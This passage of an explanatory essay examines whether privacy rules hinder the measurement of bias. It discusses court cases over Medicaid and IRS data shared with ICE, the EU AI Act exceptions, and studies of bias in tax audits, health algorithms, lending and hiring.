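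Twenty-two states eventually joined a lawsuit against the policy. Federal judge Vince Chhabria blocked it in August 2025 because the government had not explained why it changed course. After the government gave an explanation, he allowed part of the sharing. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), dated December 29, he held that federal law "clearly authorized" ICE to obtain basic details, such as addresses and birth dates, of people living in the country unlawfully. He also barred the government from sharing those states' medical records or any data on their citizens and permanent residents.

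The government soon exceeded those limits. According to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), health officials sent ICE a file on January 7, 2026, with data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. ICE passed the file to Palantir. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, but by July health officials had mistakenly sent ICE the same file again. ICE said it deleted the second copy without using it for law enforcement. A day after finding that copy, ICE discovered that half a dozen of its users still had the January file. An ICE official acknowledged that it was hard to be sure the agency had found every version. Palantir said it had purged the data. On September 3, Chhabria also put the records of people with valid visas off limits, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

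Tax records have stronger protection. After Watergate, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing them with other agencies except under strict conditions. Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that in July 2025 the IRS began processing ICE's requests for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law requires ICE to supply an address for each person first. The IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code.

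Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the IRS's practice of sharing taxpayer data with ICE in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of November 21. By then, the IRS had shared 47,289 records. She later found that it had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times," according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. That number is about 90 percent of the records shared, but the IRS said it had wrongly added address information in less than 5 percent of cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*.

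On February 24, 2026, in a separate suit, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to halt the agreement between the agencies, as Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026) reports. The court read the tax code as allowing the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request. On September 8, it upheld Kollar-Kotelly's injunction because the IRS had not ensured that the requests were valid. Immigration authorities may therefore use tax records only if they meet the conditions Congress set.

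A third dispute concerns records that the government combined from several sources. In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, told staff to compile lists of people it suspected of voting illegally as noncitizens. The records came from state and local governments, among other sources, and agents were to question people in nine states. In October, nurses' unions, two local governments and a Latino voting group won a temporary block from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (*Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Lobel wants connected datasets for very different reasons, but records that are easy to connect are also easier to turn into such lists.

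### Can the law punish a government for misuse?

The tax system is a useful test of Lobel's approach because it already resembles what she recommends. The IRS compels people to provide detailed information, and the law protects them by restricting what the agency may do with it. That restriction gave the courts a clear rule to enforce. But by the time Kollar-Kotelly stopped the disclosures, the IRS had apparently disclosed every record it had matched, since it said it could match only 47,289 of the people ICE asked about. An injunction can forbid further disclosure, but it cannot undo earlier disclosures, and the Medicaid case shows how difficult it is to delete every copy.

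Punishing misuse also works only if the law treats the new use as misuse. Medicaid applicants had an official assurance, but the agencies replaced it with a new policy. Chhabria found that Congress had already given immigration authorities a right to the basic data. The agencies had given "little to no weight" to the interests of unlawfully present people who had relied on the old policy, and he accepted that reasoning under a standard that defers heavily to the government. A law written to punish companies for misusing data would not have helped these applicants.

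These cases are weaker evidence for data minimization than they may seem. Medicaid and the IRS need people's addresses to do their work, so a rule against unnecessary collection would still have let them collect most of the disputed data. The missing protection was a firm limit on reuse, which Lobel can support without giving up her argument. She can also fairly point out that patients would be worse off if Medicaid kept no records at all.

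Lobel's comparison is less persuasive for information that an agency would collect only to measure inequality. The agency could run its program without that information, and a later government could demand any of it. The Economic Policy Institute warns that fear of immigration enforcement may make immigrant families, including members who are citizens, less likely to seek health care. If they stay away, medical data will represent them even less well, which is the problem she set out to solve.

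Lobel wrote her reply to the symposium more than two years before the Medicaid and tax disputes, so it does not address them. Her general position could support a law that forbids agencies to use equality data against the people in it. But a later Congress could repeal that law once the data existed, much as Congress relaxed census confidentiality in 1942.

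## Do privacy rules stop bias from being found and corrected?

Lobel argues that privacy rules keep organizations from measuring bias and that more complete data would help correct it. Evidence on both claims comes from US agencies, which have been subject to a form of data minimization for half a century, and from studies of bias in taxes, medicine, lending and hiring, which used very different amounts of personal data.

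### Why US agencies often cannot measure bias

The Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate, requires federal agencies to collect only the personal information they need for their work, use it only for the purpose that justified collecting it, and share it only under limited exceptions. In *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat the law as a large experiment in data minimization. Their work is independent of Lobel's, but it is the strongest evidence for her claim that such rules can hide inequality.

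In 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programs served racial and other groups equally. Gupta and colleagues read the 25 available plans that agencies filed in response and found that 21 listed a lack of demographic data as an obstacle. They also examined ten agencies that handle many claims, such as those for food aid, tax refunds and patents. None systematically collected demographic data that it could link to its programs' performance. The housing department had data on the race of people who received disaster aid but not of those who were refused it, so nobody could tell whether some groups were refused more often. Until the early 2020s, officials in the food stamp program sometimes guessed applicants' race from their appearance.

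Privacy law caused only part of this. For many farm and small business loans, the barrier was the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an antidiscrimination law that restricts lenders from asking applicants about race. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 delayed a plan to ask some Medicare enrollees about race, because it usually requires agencies to seek White House approval and public comment before they add a question to a form. Repealing data minimization rules would not change either law.

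The Privacy Act has exceptions for statistical research, staff who need a record to do their jobs, and "routine use" compatible with the original purpose. None explicitly covers testing for bias, and agencies tend to read unclear law cautiously. In a federal survey that Gupta and colleagues cite, 47 of 79 respondents said that statutes made it hard to link records, but 66 blamed other regulations and policies. Only 19 percent called legal limits the most significant barrier to using data as evidence.

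The researchers also found that some organizations resisted finding out because they feared bad publicity, political trouble or lawsuits. Lobel wants the EEOC to collect pay data by sex and race, and the White House budget office approved such a plan in 2016. It halted the plan a year later, partly on privacy grounds, and a federal judge revived it in 2019. Employers' representatives had raised privacy concerns early on, and the EEOC had reexamined its standards so that published tables would not expose small groups. The episode fits Lobel's argument that privacy can protect those with power.

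In the policy brief *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023) suggest how agencies could measure bias without abandoning data minimization. They argue that an agency needs demographic data to serve people equitably, so collecting it can satisfy a rule that allows only necessary data. They also suggest separating staff who test for bias from staff who run the program. For example, Treasury's tax analysts could receive race data from the census that the IRS's audit teams could not see.

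Since 2025, political decisions have probably discouraged efforts to find and correct bias more than privacy law has. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That April he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in December the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for recipients of federal money. Federal agencies now have less reason to look for disparities, whatever data they hold. But an executive order cannot repeal the statute under which workers sue over disparate impact, and states can set their own rules. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years.

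### What the exceptions allow

The GDPR is less of an obstacle to bias audits than its default rules suggest. A company may process personal data without consent if it has a legal duty or a legitimate interest, among other grounds. The exceptions to the ban on processing special category data include explicit consent, research, and a "substantial public interest" recognized in law. Companies have often read these grounds and exceptions narrowly. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that interpretations of the GDPR have kept technical teams from seeing race and ethnicity data.

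The EU has since made the public-interest exception much clearer for AI. Under its 2024 AI Act, developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit, must examine their data for bias and use data that is sufficiently representative. Article 10 of the Act also covers how they collected the data and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. These rules come close to the duty Lobel wants, although they govern the datasets developers use and give nobody a right to be included in one.

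The Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. It gives the example of scoring tools that assess applications for public permits, which can keep some groups from services. An organization that relies on the permission must meet six conditions:

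- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organization applies strong security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
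- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions address several of the critics' fears about reuse, but two of the conditions make auditing harder. On a plain reading, the ban on access by other parties prevents a company from giving the data to an outside auditor. The deletion rule could force a company to collect the data again when it updates its system.

According to Mondaq, EU data protection authorities wanted to limit the permission to cases where the risk from bias was serious enough. The final text lets the newly covered organizations use it only for bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It also states that they have no obligation to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems do have that obligation, but the same regulation delayed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the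 new deadlines for high-risk systems in 2027 and 2028. Until then, European law permits organizations to test for bias with sensitive data but doesn't require any of them to test.

Separate proposals would amend the GDPR itself, though even the original version would have kept the data minimization rule that Lobel criticizes. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that AI development could count as a legitimate interest, but that companies would still have to minimize data and let people object. EDRi, a digital rights group that wants the package rejected, reported in March that a compromise among member states had dropped several of the changes (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) wrote on July 1 that the proposals still had to go through the legislative process.

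The failed American Data Privacy and Protection Act also allowed bias testing. The version that a House committee approved in July 2022 banned discriminatory uses of personal data but exempted companies' tests of their own systems to prevent or reduce unlawful discrimination. It would also have required the largest data holders to assess whether certain algorithms had a disparate impact. Because the exemption was in the antidiscrimination section, not the minimization clause, a cautious company might still have hesitated to run such tests, but the drafters evidently did not intend the minimization clause to prevent audits.

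### Finding bias with fewer records

An audit can use far fewer records than training does. Suppose a system is right for 95 percent of one group and 60 percent of another. An auditor who records the group membership of 100 people from each group can estimate that 35-point gap to within about 11 points. Detecting smaller gaps requires more people. The auditor would need about 430 from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 95 and 90 percent. Gupta and colleagues note that sample surveys spare most people from answering, but are expensive and must deliberately include extra members of small groups.

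Sometimes existing text contains enough information, as in the pronoun search that Roberts retells. The search found that 67 percent of the medical-device reports involved women, but that does not by itself show that devices are more dangerous for them. If women also had 67 percent of the devices, the risk per device would be the same for men and women. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many men and women use each device, which is an argument for the connected data Lobel wants.

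Researchers can also estimate race from surname and address. The usual method combines two kinds of census figures. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black. Suppose also that a person's neighborhood is home to 20 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 5 of every 100,000 other people. The analyst multiplies the surname share by the neighborhood rate for each group, then divides the result for Black people by the total:

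(0.4 × 20) / (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5) = 8 / 11 = 73%

Based on the surname alone, the estimated chance that this person is Black was 40 percent, and adding the address raises it to 73 percent. The calculation assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race, and that assumption is often not quite true.

Even small errors can distort a comparison. Imagine 10,000 taxpayers, of whom 2,000 are Black. The tax agency audits 3 percent of the Black taxpayers and 1 percent of the others. An analyst labels the right number of people as Black, but 600 of those 2,000 are not Black, and another 600 Black taxpayers are in the wrong group. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets audited, the apparent audit rates are:

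Labeled Black: (1,400 × 3% + 600 × 1%) / 2,000 = 2.4%

Labeled other: (600 × 3% + 7,400 × 1%) / 8,000 = 1.15%

Black taxpayers face three times the audit rate of others, but the analyst finds only about twice the rate. The analyst can also overestimate the gap. If the agency audits everyone more often in mostly Black neighborhoods, the analyst may mistake some of the effect of living there for an effect of race.

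The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated it from names and addresses in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025), a study of about 148 million US tax returns. They used one calculation that tends to understate the racial gap in audit rates and another that tends to overstate it, and tested their assumptions against voter records in which people had stated their race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Data minimization made the measurement less precise but did not prevent it, and even the low end of the range is a large disparity.

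A third party can supply the missing information instead. The Social Security Administration stopped collecting race data directly in 2002 and now links its records with those of other agencies, mainly the Census Bureau, as Gupta and colleagues describe. People don't have to fill out another form, but the method depends on the census having asked them about race. The IRS says that confidentiality laws keep it from acquiring census data this way. Estimates from surnames also depend on census answers. These methods reduce the number of organizations that must record race, but they still require at least one to do so.

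Companies can also measure differences between groups without gathering everyone's answers in one place. In differentially private federated statistics, each person's device keeps their data and sends only what the company needs to calculate group totals, with random noise to hide individual answers. Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics* recommends that experts on social inequality help define the groups and weigh privacy against accuracy for each one. It also argues that companies need processes that encourage or require teams to fix the problems they find.

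### Whether more data reduces bias

The study behind Lobel's example of the health-cost algorithm supports her argument about measuring bias more than her argument for collecting larger datasets. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that did not use race in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). But the hospital had recorded its patients' race, so the researchers could compare patients of different races who had the same risk score, and they found that the Black patients were sicker. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

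The software was biased because it used cost as a proxy for need, so adding millions of patients would not have removed the bias. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to make the software predict health as well as cost, their measure of bias fell by 84 percent. They needed race data to find the bias and detailed health records to choose a better target, but they did not need to recruit more Black patients. Simulations in the tax study suggest that the IRS could similarly reduce the disparity by looking for all underreported tax instead of mainly for wrongly claimed credits.

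Before Lobel's book appeared, Columbia law professor Talia Gillis tested whether lenders could prevent discrimination by removing data (*The Input Fallacy*, 2022). Using Boston mortgage applications with more than 40 variables each, she trained an algorithm on 2,000 borrowers to predict who would default, then applied it to 2,000 others. Even without data on race, the algorithm rated minority borrowers as riskier on the whole. When Gillis also removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race, the gap in predicted risk between the typical white and minority borrower narrowed but did not disappear. It narrowed partly because an algorithm with less information gives everyone more similar predictions.

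Algorithms can often infer a trait that is missing from their data. Gillis could predict from the other variables whether a borrower was older or younger than the area's median age. Given one borrower from each side of the median, the algorithm would correctly identify the older one about 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure for marital status was about 90 percent.

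Those predictions used real data, but the defaults in the mortgage experiment were simulated. Gillis derived them from a model of which applications lenders had rejected, adjusted to match public default figures. If lenders had rejected some minority applicants unfairly, the simulation could count the lenders' prejudice as a risk of default. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about real borrowers, though the experiment shows why deleting a few columns of data may not remove a disparity.

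More information about each borrower can both help and harm the same group. About a fifth of US adults had no credit record or too thin a record to score in 2010, and lenders could use other kinds of data to lend to some of them. But Gillis also explains that an algorithm with more variables separates people more finely, which can widen the gap between what white and minority borrowers pay. Including race also has unpredictable effects. If colleges discriminate against minority applicants, the lack of a degree is weaker evidence of a minority borrower's ability, and an algorithm that uses race can account for this. In other cases, using race could widen the gap.

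Gillis concludes that regulators should test an algorithm's results instead of restricting its inputs. They can do this for mortgages because the law requires mortgage lenders to collect demographic data. In *The Transparency Machine*, her contribution to the symposium on Lobel's book, she points out that other lenders are limited in collecting such data to monitor disparate impact. She agrees with Lobel that society must collect the information needed to measure equality. Her simulation supports collecting data on race for audits, but it does not show that lenders should gather more data of every kind.

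The best-known evidence that withholding data can increase discrimination comes from "ban the box" laws, which forbid employers to ask about criminal records on job applications. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. They randomly varied whether an applicant had a criminal record and whether the name suggested a Black or a white man. Among employers that had asked about records, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43 percent more afterward. Employers that could no longer see a record apparently relied more on stereotypes about who had one.

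Evidence on actual employment is less consistent. Doleac and Hansen (2020) found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser later corrected errors in how that study coded the laws. They still found the reduction in one national survey, but no clear effect in a larger one.

The experiment supports Lobel's warning that people denied one fact about an applicant will judge by something else. It is weaker evidence against data minimization, because these laws hid the criminal record but not the name, and employers could usually ask about the record later. An employer that hid both would have less to base a stereotype on. The experiment also exposed racial bias without using anyone's personal data, since Agan and Starr invented all the applicants.
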